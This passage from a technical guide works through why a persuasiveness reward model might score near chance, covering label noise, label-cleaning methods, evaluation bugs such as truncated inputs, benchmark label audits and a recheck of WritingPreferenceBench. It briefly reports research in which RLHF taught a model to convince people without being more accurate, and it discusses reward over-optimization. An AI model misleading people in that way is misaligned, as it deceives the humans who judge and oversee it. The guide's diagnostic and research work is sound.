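Sampling error and label noise make the tram team's score hard to interpret, but they don't explain why it is so far below 96%. Five possible explanations for the gap lead to different predictions.

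| Explanation | What it predicts about the training pairs | What it predicts about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative training labels (label failure) | Readers match the labels about half the time, or a giveaway such as length predicts the labels almost perfectly | The score stays near 50% however many readers judge each pair |
| Labels for a different quality (construct mismatch) | Readers match the labels when asked which essay sounds persuasive, but not when the measure is changed opinions | The score rises when the test measures the same quality as the training labels |
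| A faulty test (evaluation failure) | Readers match the labels, and no giveaway explains them | The score rises with more readers, more suitable pairs or corrected scoring |
| A model that can't represent the quality | Readers match the labels, and no giveaway explains them | Other models or people do well, but this model stays near 50% even after training on the test readers' choices |
| No shared preference | Readers make the same choices when asked again, but differ from one another | The score rises when the model has information about the individual reader |

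The 96% rules out random training labels, because no model could predict those on new pairs. Ordinary labelling mistakes are also an unlikely cause, since *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the training labels were reversed. More plausibly, the model learned to rely on a giveaway such as hedging, which would no longer help it on essays by confident human writers.

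Construct mismatch could produce the same two scores without any giveaway, if the model learned to recognise forceful language and the test readers chose the essay they believed. The team would then have a working model of forceful language, which it may be able to use.

A near-chance score can result from a model's training data rather than a limit in the model, even when many models fail. Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing systems on the designers' choices, and all scored between 49.9% and 54.3%. Versions of one model with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored within a point of each other. But a small network that the team trained on the designers' choices, using image and text representations from a two-billion-parameter model, reached 61.1%. Much of the problem was evidently that the existing systems had learned other people's preferences, mostly about photo-like images. A near-chance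 score is good evidence of a limit in the model itself only if the model was trained on the right labels.

A low score is also not enough to show that people lack a shared preference. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that the best of seven reward models scored below 70% on subjective tasks, and concludes that people have no unified preference and typically split about 70 to 30. But careless labels, a mismatch or a weak model could also keep scores that low.

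*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. Reward models given no information about the user scored at most 70% to 75%, while a judge given the user's own criteria scored 98% to 99%. This gap is expected when preferences are personal, although the benchmark's designers built those criteria into its answers. The models without user information still scored far above chance, because personal criteria overlap with general ones such as clear structure. Differences in taste alone might therefore not lower a score to 53%, unless the two essays were about equally good in every general respect.

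Low agreement can come from people who answer at random, people who share a weak preference, or factions with incompatible tastes. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these by counting how often the majority's preferences ran in a circle. If five people rank four designs at random, a circle appears about 21% of the time. The team expected factions to raise this rate and a weak shared preference to lower it. The rates were between 6% and 15% across nine criteria, so the team concluded that the designers had a weak shared preference. This is good evidence against random answers but weaker evidence against factions, because if two factions had exactly opposite tastes, the larger one would win every vote and there would be no circles.

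Several of these explanations can be true at once. The tram model might have learned partly from hedging and partly from forceful language, and then been tested against the judgments of inconsistent readers. Fixing only one problem might raise the score by two or three points, too little for a 300-pair test to detect.

### Scores well below 50%

Suppose the reward model had matched only 105 of the 300 labels, or 35%. The 95% interval would run from about 30% to 40%, so chance would be very unlikely to explain the score. The model must have learned something related to the readers' choices, because reversing all its predictions would match 65% of the labels.

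Random label errors can't explain a score well below 50% unless more than half the labels are wrong, because otherwise they only pull scores toward 50%. Researchers should first check for a simple mistake, such as swapping the columns for the chosen and rejected essays. If there is none, the model has probably learned a cue that favors the wrong essays on this test.

LAION-Aesthetic-V2, one of the systems in Zhu and colleagues' study, rates how attractive an image is and does not take the brief as input. It scored 41.1% when designers judged whether an image contained the text the brief required, and 54.7% on visual hierarchy, which depends more on appearance. Perhaps the more attractive images tended to have worse text.

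An overall score near 50% can also hide a preference for longer essays. If the longer essay won half of the tram team's 300 pairs, a model could score 80% on those and 26% on the rest, for an average of 53%. That model would be choosing the longer essay in more than three-quarters of the pairs, not guessing.

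## Testing the training labels

Bad training labels are an obvious possible cause when a reward model scores 53%. Consistent mistakes in the labels do more harm than random ones, which are rarely enough to explain such a score because a reward model can learn the right ranking from labels that are often wrong. A team can find many of the consistent mistakes with a few simple tests.

### Why random errors rarely bring accuracy down to chance

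Suppose 80% of readers would prefer tram essay A to essay B, and a labelling fault flips a share e of all labels at random. The chance that a label favours A is then

chance = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (0.8 − 0.5)

The ideal gap between the two reward scores is ln(chance / (1 − chance)), as it was for soft labels.

| Labels flipped | Chance that a label favours A | Ideal score gap | Higher-scoring essay |
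|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | A |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | A |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | A |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 | B |

Flipped labels shrink the gap, but A stays ahead until half of them are wrong. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which essay scores higher, so a model with enough training pairs could lose no accuracy at all. (Wrong labels in the test set are another matter, since they lower the noise ceiling however many pairs the test has.)

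Wrong labels can greatly increase the number of pairs needed. As a rough guide, if a fraction e of the labels is wrong, detecting a weak pattern takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as it would if every label were correct. That is about six times as many when 30% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a wrong label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lets the error rate depend on the text, and shows that where errors are likely, training mostly pushes the model toward the wrong answer. For example, if a labeller nearly always picks the longer essay, the reward model will learn to rank the longer essay higher in most pairs where the shorter one is better, even if only a quarter of all the labels are wrong.

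### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, 20% by 2.5 points and 30% by 4.5 points. With 30% swapped, the smaller model was still right on more than 61% of test pairs, and it fell to chance only at 50%. The dataset already contained mistakes, so the true label error rates were higher than the percentages swapped.

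*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found similar results on four datasets, with models of up to seven billion parameters. After the team flipped 30% of the labels, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Those percentages make the models look a little better than they were, because a model that fell from 70% accuracy to random guessing would still keep 71% of its original accuracy. The worst result, 78.9% for a Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, would mean a fall from 70% accuracy to about 55%, but most of the others were above 90%. The models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as the errors increased, which is consistent with the table above.

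Errors in the training labels reduce a reward model's accuracy on subtle comparisons sooner than on obvious ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the labels in a human-labelled dataset with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The labels had seven levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, so a random label often still favoured the correct answer. Replacing half the labels therefore removes about as much information as flipping a quarter of them. RewardBench's Chat category pairs a good answer with a bad one, while the paired answers in Chat Hard are closer in quality.

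| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent share flipped | Chat | Chat Hard | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| All | 50% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 53.2% |

With three-quarters of the labels replaced, the model still judged 87% of the Chat pairs correctly but lost almost all of its ability to pick the better response in Chat Hard pairs. Two competent tram essays resemble a Chat Hard pair more than a Chat pair, so a persuasiveness model is more vulnerable to random errors than the averages suggest. Mistakes about the strength of a preference did far less damage. When the team moved every label one level up or down the scale, the average was 84.6%.

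### Harm that accuracy doesn't reveal

A reward model can keep most of its accuracy and still become much less useful. In Wu's experiment, the average score gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu then used reward models of the smaller size to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and a model trained on the unaltered labels scored the picks. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model, even the one trained with half its labels swapped, gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a rising reward is not evidence that the labels were good.

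In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that label noise also contributes to over-optimization, which happens when a policy's reward keeps rising after its answers start getting worse. They wanted a cheap way to simulate human labelling. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did, but policies trained on its labels showed no over-optimization, while those trained on human labels did. To reproduce the human pattern, the team had to use 13 AI annotators and flip 25% of their labels at random. Flipping labels alone also seemed to cause some over-optimization.

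Training on the noisy simulated labels did not improve the policy. People preferred its answers to a reference model's 43% of the time, compared with 44% before that training. The rate was 50% for a policy trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels and 55% for one trained on human labels. Consistent AI labels were therefore better for training than noisy ones, but they led to overestimates of how long a team could safely keep optimizing.

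### Whether noise explains the Chat Hard scores

One result from *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* seems to contradict this evidence of robustness. A Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF scored below 55% on Chat Hard, even without added errors. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to noise in the labels. Most of the models in the original study were also too weak on Chat Hard to show the effect of extra noise. A model already near chance has little accuracy to lose, so its stable score is not evidence of robustness.

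There is good evidence that the data was at fault. The much larger Llama 3 70B also scored no higher than 60% on Chat Hard when trained on HH-RLHF or either of two other older datasets, so a weak model can't be the whole explanation. It scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, a newer and more carefully labelled dataset.

Whether the fault was random noise is less clear, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in what the annotators were looking for. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups erred independently and equally often, roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, that much noise left Chat Hard accuracy at 64%. Noise probably explains part of the low HH-RLHF score, and a consistent preference for the wrong features could explain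 the rest. Noise is a weaker explanation for UltraFeedback, because its labels come from GPT-4, whose errors are more likely to be biased than random.

### Six tests, from cheapest to most expensive

The tram team can begin by training the reward model repeatedly on 100 of its pairs until the model gets nearly all of them right. If the model can't, something in the training is broken. The software may be cutting off the ends of the essays, or the same pair may appear twice with opposite labels. Success shows that training works, but not that the labels are accurate, because a large model can memorise 100 random labels too.

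The next test is the model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, about issues absent from the training set. A score near 50% means the model found no pattern in the labels, perhaps because they are random or too few. The tram model scored 96%, which would be the best possible score if 4% of the held-out labels were randomly wrong, so there can be very few random errors. The labels could still be predictable for the wrong reason.

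A rule that always picks the longer essay needs no training. If it scores 90% on the held-out pairs, the reward model's 96% is much less impressive. The team can then test the model on pairs of nearly equal length, and try similar rules for hedges, numbers and "we". People may really prefer longer texts, as both the crowdworkers and the AI annotators in *AlpacaFarm* did, so a successful length rule doesn't prove that the labels are bad. But it does mean the team can't tell from the labels whether its model has learned anything else.

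The fourth test repeats the training after swapping a random half of the labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) explains the reasoning in an experiment on labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. Labels flipped with a 50% chance are independent of the truth, so training on them removes the signal rather than testing robustness to noise. The model trained on the original labels should score clearly higher than several models trained on swapped labels. If it doesn't, its score depends little on the labels.

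A model trained on shuffled labels won't necessarily score 50%. With every label random, Afsharrad and colleagues' model scored 44% on Chat Hard and 67% on reasoning. Wu found that a model trained with half its labels swapped still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu contrasts this with 0.16 for the clean model, but the two figures are different kinds of correlation and aren't comparable. A model that favors longer answers would beat chance on contrastive pairs in which the persuasive essay is usually longer, even if it had learned nothing from the labels. A length bias in a finished reward model therefore doesn't prove that its labels had one.

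For the fifth test, an AI labeller judges a few hundred of the pairs without seeing their labels, once in each order. If it changes its choice on 40% of them, position bias alone would make about 20% of its labels wrong in a single-order run. The team should also repeat some pairs in the same order, to separate position bias from inconsistency. Asking the labeller whether it is sure is a poor substitute. When Wu told AI judges that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Stable verdicts are reassuring but can still be wrong, since a labeller that always prefers confident essays will do so in both orders.

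The most informative test, and the slowest, is to have people relabel 200 training pairs blind. They see the essays in random order and don't know which one the prompt asked to be persuasive. They should answer the same question as the readers in the final test, and at least two people should judge each pair so that the team can estimate the noise ceiling. If readers agree on only 56% of the pairs, the ceiling is about 67%, so labels that match a single reader 67% of the time would be excellent. The same match rate would be poor if readers agreed on 90% of the pairs.

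With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. A sample of this size is enough to detect labels that readers clearly reject, but not to distinguish fairly good labels from very good ones when the readers are inconsistent.

Reading the pairs can also reveal mistakes that accuracy scores don't show. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

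### Reading the two accuracies together

Accuracy on pairs from the same source and accuracy on the human test are more informative together than separately.

| | Human test well above 50% | Human test near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Same-source pairs well above 50%** | The labels carry useful information about what readers prefer | Construct mismatch, a giveaway in the training pairs, or a faulty test |
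| **Same-source pairs near 50%** | Noisy labels from which the model has still learned something, or a very small held-out set | Label failure, too few pairs, broken training, or a model that can't learn the quality |

The bottom-left result is possible, though it looks odd. If 40% of the labels are randomly wrong, a perfect model would score only 60% on held-out pairs labelled the same way, but could score much higher on a test carefully labelled by humans.

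The tram model scored 96% on pairs from the same source and 53% on the human test, which puts it in the top right. Broken training and random labels are therefore no longer plausible explanations. The labels record something the model can easily recognise, but either the readers were judging something else or the test failed to show that they were judging the same thing. The readers would be judging something else if, for example, the labels followed a giveaway such as hedging, because they would then record how the two prompts' outputs tend to differ and not how readers respond to them.

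The blind relabelling can help narrow down the cause. Suppose (these figures are again invented) that readers match 88% of the labels when asked which essay sounds more persuasive, but only 52% when asked which one convinced them. If these readers agree with one another well on both questions, the labels are a good guide to which essay sounds persuasive but nearly useless for telling which one persuades readers. If the readers match the labels on both questions, the labels are probably accurate for pairs of this kind. The problem then most likely lies in the human test, unless the model relied on a giveaway in the training pairs that is missing from the test essays.

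### When people give unreliable labels

This treats the human relabelling as the standard, but people are not always consistent either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same annotator had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. One annotator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

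The team argue that many such answers don't express a preference. People asked for a rating will give one even if they have no opinion, or will form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. It would therefore be pointless for the tram team to add a reward model for each reader if the readers have no stable preferences to learn.

For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful, mostly because the consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. That doesn't show the consistent annotators were right, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 will also be very consistent, partly because the scale goes no higher. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Their annotators scored single items, which is usually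 harder than choosing between two essays.

Labels from human comparisons can also be unreliable. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They did not object in 91% of these swaps. In about a fifth of all swaps, they defended the rejected answer by citing its content, so a well-written justification is weak evidence that a label is sound. The same people agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs.

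The tram team can test its labels by showing each reader a few pairs twice, some in the opposite order and some with a reworded question. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repetition can't detect readers who interpret the question differently but consistently. One reader may always take "more persuasive" to mean "more forceful", and another to mean "more likely to change my mind". The simplest remedy is to ask a few readers what they thought the question meant.

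### Finding and cleaning bad labels

If the tests show that many labels are wrong, the team can try to find them by looking for pairs where several reward models trained on the same data give the higher score to the response labeled worse, as Wang and colleagues did with ten models on HH-RLHF. In their results, models trained on the uncleaned labels at first scored higher on the original validation pairs than models trained on cleaned labels, because they had learned to reproduce the same kinds of error. On pairs labeled by GPT-4, the models trained on cleaned labels did better overall. A drop in accuracy on validation pairs from the same source as the training labels is therefore not necessarily a bad sign after cleaning.

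Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained a language model on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most reliable method used six public reward models and removed every pair where more than half of them disagreed with the label. The table compares removing these pairs with reversing their labels. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

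| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels helped on one and seriously hurt results on another. Reading 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 suggested why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any details about the products, so neither answer was much good and reversing the label didn't help. In addition, some of the flagged labels were correct. A single GPT-4o judge was less reliable than the vote, perhaps because it had to pick a winner even when both answers were bad.

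The exception is HH-RLHF, where reversing labels also worked for Wang and colleagues. Reversal may suit datasets with many clear labelling mistakes, but removal is the safer default. Yeh and Li could not measure how many bad labels each method caught, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. Their scores also come from a reward model, which may favour the same responses as the six reward models used to clean the data.

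This is a bigger problem for persuasiveness, because general reward models may be little better than chance at judging it. If six models chose at random and independently, more than half would disagree with a correct label 34% of the time. The vote would discard about a third of the data without making the remaining labels more accurate. If the models all favored confident prose, the vote would remove the pairs in which a plainer essay had won.

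Cleaning labels by human agreement has a similar weakness. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the same kind of filter as HelpSteer3, keeping only the judgments of each pair that agreed most. A standard measure of agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84, and to 0.88 after they also dropped pairs with no overall preference. The figure was bound to rise because they had kept the judgments that agreed, so the original 0.49 is a better guide to how much people shared a preference.

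A team can also leave the labels alone and correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for direct preference optimization, which works equally well with the Bradley–Terry loss:

corrected loss = ( (1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed) ) / (1 − 2e)

On average, this cancels the effect of random flips and restores the score gaps to their proper size. At e = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels carry no information about the true preferences. The guide suggests that real error rates mostly lie between 5% and 20%, but the rate for readers comparing persuasive arguments was nearer 33%. At that rate, the correction roughly doubles the weight of each label as given and subtracts about half as much for its reverse, so a small dataset would give very unstable results. Like label smoothing, it can't correct a consistent bias.

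## Testing the evaluation

Even if the tram team's labels are sound and its reward model works, a fault in the 300-pair test could keep the score at 53%. Many such faults come from the software that handles the pairs rather than the readers. The table lists seven, with a check for each.

| Fault | Effect on a working model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Score moves toward 50%, or below it if most labels in a category share an error | Show fresh readers the pairs on which strong AI judges reject the label |
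| One rating per pair | Lower noise ceiling | Have a second reader judge 100 of the pairs |
| Ties forced into a choice | Some labels are coin tosses | Offer "no difference" and report how many readers choose it |
| Truncated inputs | Model judges essays without their endings | Add a marker word to the end of each text and confirm that it reaches the model |
| Unparsed verdicts | Missing verdicts count as errors or vanish | Count the verdicts and read the ones the program couldn't interpret |
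| Swapped columns | 70% becomes 30%, or 50% if the swap affects half the rows | Include 20 pairs with an obvious winner |
| Categories too small | A category's score can be almost anything | Print the number of pairs beside every percentage |

A partial swap of the columns is harder to notice than a complete one, which drops a good model's score far below 50%. Suppose the survey site shows each pair in random order and records whether the reader chose the left or the right essay, but the scoring program always treats the left one as essay A. About half the labels are then reversed at random, and every model scores about 50%, however good it is. Twenty pairs that each match a competent essay with gibberish would expose the bug, because about ten of the labels would mark the gibberish as better.

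Unparsed verdicts affect only generative models, because a program has to search their written answers for an "A" or a "B". If a model judges 70% of pairs correctly but the program can't find a verdict in a random 20% of its answers, counting those answers as errors gives a score of 56%. Dropping them gives 70%, but this overstates a model's accuracy if its unparsed answers are mostly on hard pairs.

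*OSCAR* (2026), a study of AI rankings, kept ties in its human votes and counted each one as half a win for each side. This removes the randomness of a forced choice, but ties still pull accuracy toward 50%, so the team should also report accuracy on the decided pairs alone. Ties can be common. In *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), visitors to a website compared two AI texts and picked the one with more slop, meaning stiff, repetitive prose. Of 1,587 votes, 378 marked both texts. The older votes can't be checked because they lack a record of exactly which texts the visitor saw.

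Another check is to count repeated pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026) notes that the released test set of LitBench, the benchmark of Reddit stories, contains some comparisons more than once. A repeat adds no new information about the stories, so a confidence interval based on all 2,480 records will be slightly too narrow.

### Texts cut short

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and software often drops the excess without warning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning made a language model better at convincing people of its answers without making the answers more accurate. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

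A 2026 reanalysis of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software cut each story to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The team became suspicious because their trained models favored one letter, either A or B, giving it in about 98% of answers.

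The team then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When the team cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, though those judges had other help. The reanalysis covered only one of the paper's settings and didn't repeat its experiments with people.

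The text was cut off during training here, but a similar cut in a test would hide what a reward model has learned. A persuasive essay's main appeal often comes at the end, and a model can't give credit for an appeal missing from its input. The reanalysis used the marker check from the table for a second task, on programming. The team added an end marker to every problem, applied the original 384-token limit, and found the marker missing from roughly 30% of the problems.

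The creative writing texts in the WritingPreferenceBench pairs that Chen and colleagues reused have a median length of about 2,179 tokens. A generative model that reads both texts together would therefore exceed a 4,096-token limit on a typical pair, while a scalar model reads one text at a time and has more room for each one.

If a pair is too long for a model's input limit, the safest course is to exclude it and report how many pairs were excluded. *EnGRICH* excluded 23 of 1,287 pairs for one model and 40 for another; the counts differ because the models split text into tokens differently. Accuracy can drop even when a long text fits. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models with high overall scores did significantly worse on long texts, and that the effects of length and of an error's position varied between models. Reporting scores separately for short and long pairs would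 reveal such a problem.

### An audit of benchmark labels

Psychologists use item response theory to find bad exam questions. If the best students keep getting a question "wrong" while weaker ones guess it right, the answer key probably contains a mistake. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. They described each model's chance of matching an item's label with the formula

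chance of a match = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a × (ability − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model matches the label with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. If the label is right, d should be close to 1, even on a hard item, but d will be low if the label is wrong, because strong models will choose the other answer.

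Land and Bikel first estimated every model's ability, using items on which better models generally did better. They then fitted the formula to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the formula fitted better with d at 0. For example, they would flag an item if five of the ten weakest models matched its label, but only two of the ten in the middle and none of the ten strongest did.

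This flagged 874 items, or about 5% of those they could analyse. After reading models' arguments for both sides, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding matters of taste, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it barely changed the ranking of suspicious items.

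The results for RewardBench varied by category.

| RewardBench category | Items analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 196 | 26 (13%) |
| Chat Hard | 412 | 41 (10%) |
| Safety | 398 | 15 (4%) |
| Reasoning | 1,120 | 4 (under 1%) |

Many of the Chat labels are inferred from models' overall win rates. Part of the category comes from AlpacaEval, which provides prompts and these win rates but no preferences between particular answers. RewardBench took two models with very different win rates and labelled the stronger model's answer as better. People checked the resulting rankings, but without separate criteria for the content.

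A label that favours the better model's answer is wrong whenever that model gives the worse answer. One prompt asks for a climber's account of reaching the summit of Everest. The answer labelled better begins with a statement that an AI has no emotions, while the other is written as the climber. Every Chat item that Land and Bikel confirmed by hand as a problem came from AlpacaEval.

Chat Hard has a related problem because some of its labels come from GPT-4's scores. In one case, GPT-4 scored a long list of business customs in Japan higher than a short, accurate one, even though the long list included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

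Errors on this scale would lower a good model's score, but not to chance. If all 26 flagged Chat labels were wrong, a perfect model would still match about 91% of the category's 280 labels. The problem is worse in the hard chat category of RM-Bench, the test of fine distinctions, where the audit flagged 32% of the items. Each pair there has a very short correct answer and a detailed, well-formatted one that is supposed to contain an error, to test whether a model prefers style to substance. But some of the short answers are useless. One prompt asks for a recipe, and the answer labelled better only describes the dish in a single sentence, while the other gives ingredients and steps, so a model that chooses the recipe appears to have a style bias.

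High agreement with bad labels is also suspicious. Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model that had beaten every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tests, while comparable reward models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included some of the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, and a model might also share a benchmark's labeling patterns without either having happened. Still, part of Skywork-Reward-V2's lead may come from fitting the tests.

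The method is riskier on matters of taste because it assumes that more capable models are more likely to match a correct label. If the strongest models in an audit shared GPT-4o's preference for AI prose, the method would flag nearly all the experts' labels in Synthetic Mirror as mistakes. Even on factual questions, it wrongly flagged six of 165 items from a test that experts had checked carefully, apparently because the strong models chose the same plausible wrong answers.

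The tram team should show flagged pairs to fresh readers and never reverse a label on the flag alone. The method also needs a fair number of judges. With 29 models, 90% of the top 100 suspects were real mislabels, compared with 71% with seven. A simpler method, which ranks items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label, reached 89% with the full set of models.

Labels from votes can have errors that no audit of the texts would catch. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* examined 16 kinds of label, including story upvotes and the BBC's most-read list. Of the items it selected for close reading, 54% were posted in a way or at a time that could have affected their popularity, and 49% had a feature that readers described as a matter of taste.

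### Checking WritingPreferenceBench's numbers

WritingPreferenceBench is the main source for the claim that reward models barely beat guessing on creative writing, so its numbers need the same checks. The paper gives each model's accuracy in eight genres but not the number of pairs in each genre, which can be inferred from the percentages. Nearly every judge's score on English poetry is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 pairs, and all 14 scores on Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh. The sizes inferred this way for all the genres add up to exactly the 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs that the paper reports.

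| Genre | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 321 | 172 |
| Functional documents | 242 | 107 |
| Promotional writing | 227 | 118 |
| Humour | 205 | 109 |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 59 |
| Role-playing | 29 | 13 |
| Poetry | 25 | 11 |
| Scriptwriting | 23 | 11 |

The lowest genre score in the paper's stated range, 18.2%, is therefore 2 out of 11. If all 21 models had guessed at random on both of the 11-pair Chinese genres, there would have been about a 75% chance of at least one score that low. Chance could also explain part of the large differences between genres, which the paper treats as a sign that models rely on brittle, genre-specific rules. Because some genres have so few pairs, a judge with the same true accuracy in every genre would still show a standard deviation of about nine points across the Chinese genres and six across the English ones. The zero-shot judges'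 actual standard deviations average about 11 points in both languages, so most of the Chinese variation could be chance, but some of the English variation is probably real.

English scriptwriting accounts for much of it. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% on those 23 pairs, and three got only four right. A guesser would do that badly about once in 770 attempts. The same judges averaged 62% on Chinese scripts. They may share a taste that the English annotators lacked, or some of the English labels may be wrong. Testing more judges on the same pairs wouldn't show which explanation is right, so someone should read the pairs before drawing any conclusion about scripts.

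Some of the percentages also suggest that verdicts are missing. Claude 4 Sonnet scores 50.0% on English poetry and 31.8% on English scripts, but those genres have 25 and 23 pairs, which can't produce these scores. The scores fit 12 out of 24 and 7 out of 22, so the benchmark's software probably dropped one verdict in each genre. In a later paper, Xu and colleagues report 36.4% and 45.5% for RRM-7B in the same genres, which are also impossible with the full set of pairs. Some verdicts may be missing there too, or the team may have used a different selection of pairs.

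A more serious problem is a probable copying error in the English results. AceMath-7B and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model have almost identical scores in every genre, and both average 46.8%. Without the suspect Skywork row, the scalar models' English average rises from 52.3% to about 54%. The row matters more to the paper's finding that 27-billion-parameter models do no better than smaller ones, because that comparison depends on it. Xu and colleagues reprinted the row in their own comparison.

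The averages also hide clear results. With 1,200 pairs, a guesser would land between 47.2% and 52.8% about 95% of the time. The best scalar model's 62.6% is nearly nine standard errors above 50%, while 46.8% is slightly but significantly below it. An average near 50% describes neither. The same is true of the zero-shot judges, whose overall average is 53.9%. Of their 28 scores (14 judges in two languages), 14 are above the range for guessing and five are below it. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, so reversing its choices would have given 58.0%. (Several pairs may share a prompt, which would widen the range somewhat, but not enough to change the clearest cases.)

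The paper's own statistics show large differences in length between the two answers in each pair, although the paper describes them as matched for length and Chen and colleagues repeat that description for their subset.

| | Preferred answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| English, mean length in words | 1,450 | 840 |
| English, median | 962 | 792 |
| English, standard deviation | 1,802 | 593 |
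| Chinese, mean | 1,874 | 1,458 |
| Chinese, median | 1,341 | 1,219 |
| Chinese, standard deviation | 1,968 | 1,311 |

The English winners include some very long texts, which raise the mean far more than the median. These figures don't show how often the longer answer wins, so the benchmark's developers should report the accuracy of always picking the longer answer. If a model reads only the first part of each text, truncation will mostly affect the preferred answers, and a story without an ending may well lose to a complete one. This could push a working model's score below 50%, though nobody has tested whether it did.

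The results still support the conclusion that general-purpose models often predict these annotators' choices poorly without training on them, and that accuracy varies widely between models. The claim that scalar models can't do the task is wrong, since one of them can to some extent. The paper's 30-point gap between architectures compares the best generative model with the average scalar one. Comparing the best of each in English reduces the gap to 19 points, and even that figure relies on the 81.8%, which is in doubt.

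*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, found the opposite pattern on writing. A scalar Skywork model scored 65.9% on reasoning and 67.7% on writing, while a generative model scored 65.7% on reasoning and 62.4% on writing. *RMGAP* suggests that surface differences between long texts mislead generative models. Its texts averaged 1,454 tokens, so the two benchmarks may disagree partly because of text length.

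### Pooled votes and opposed tastes

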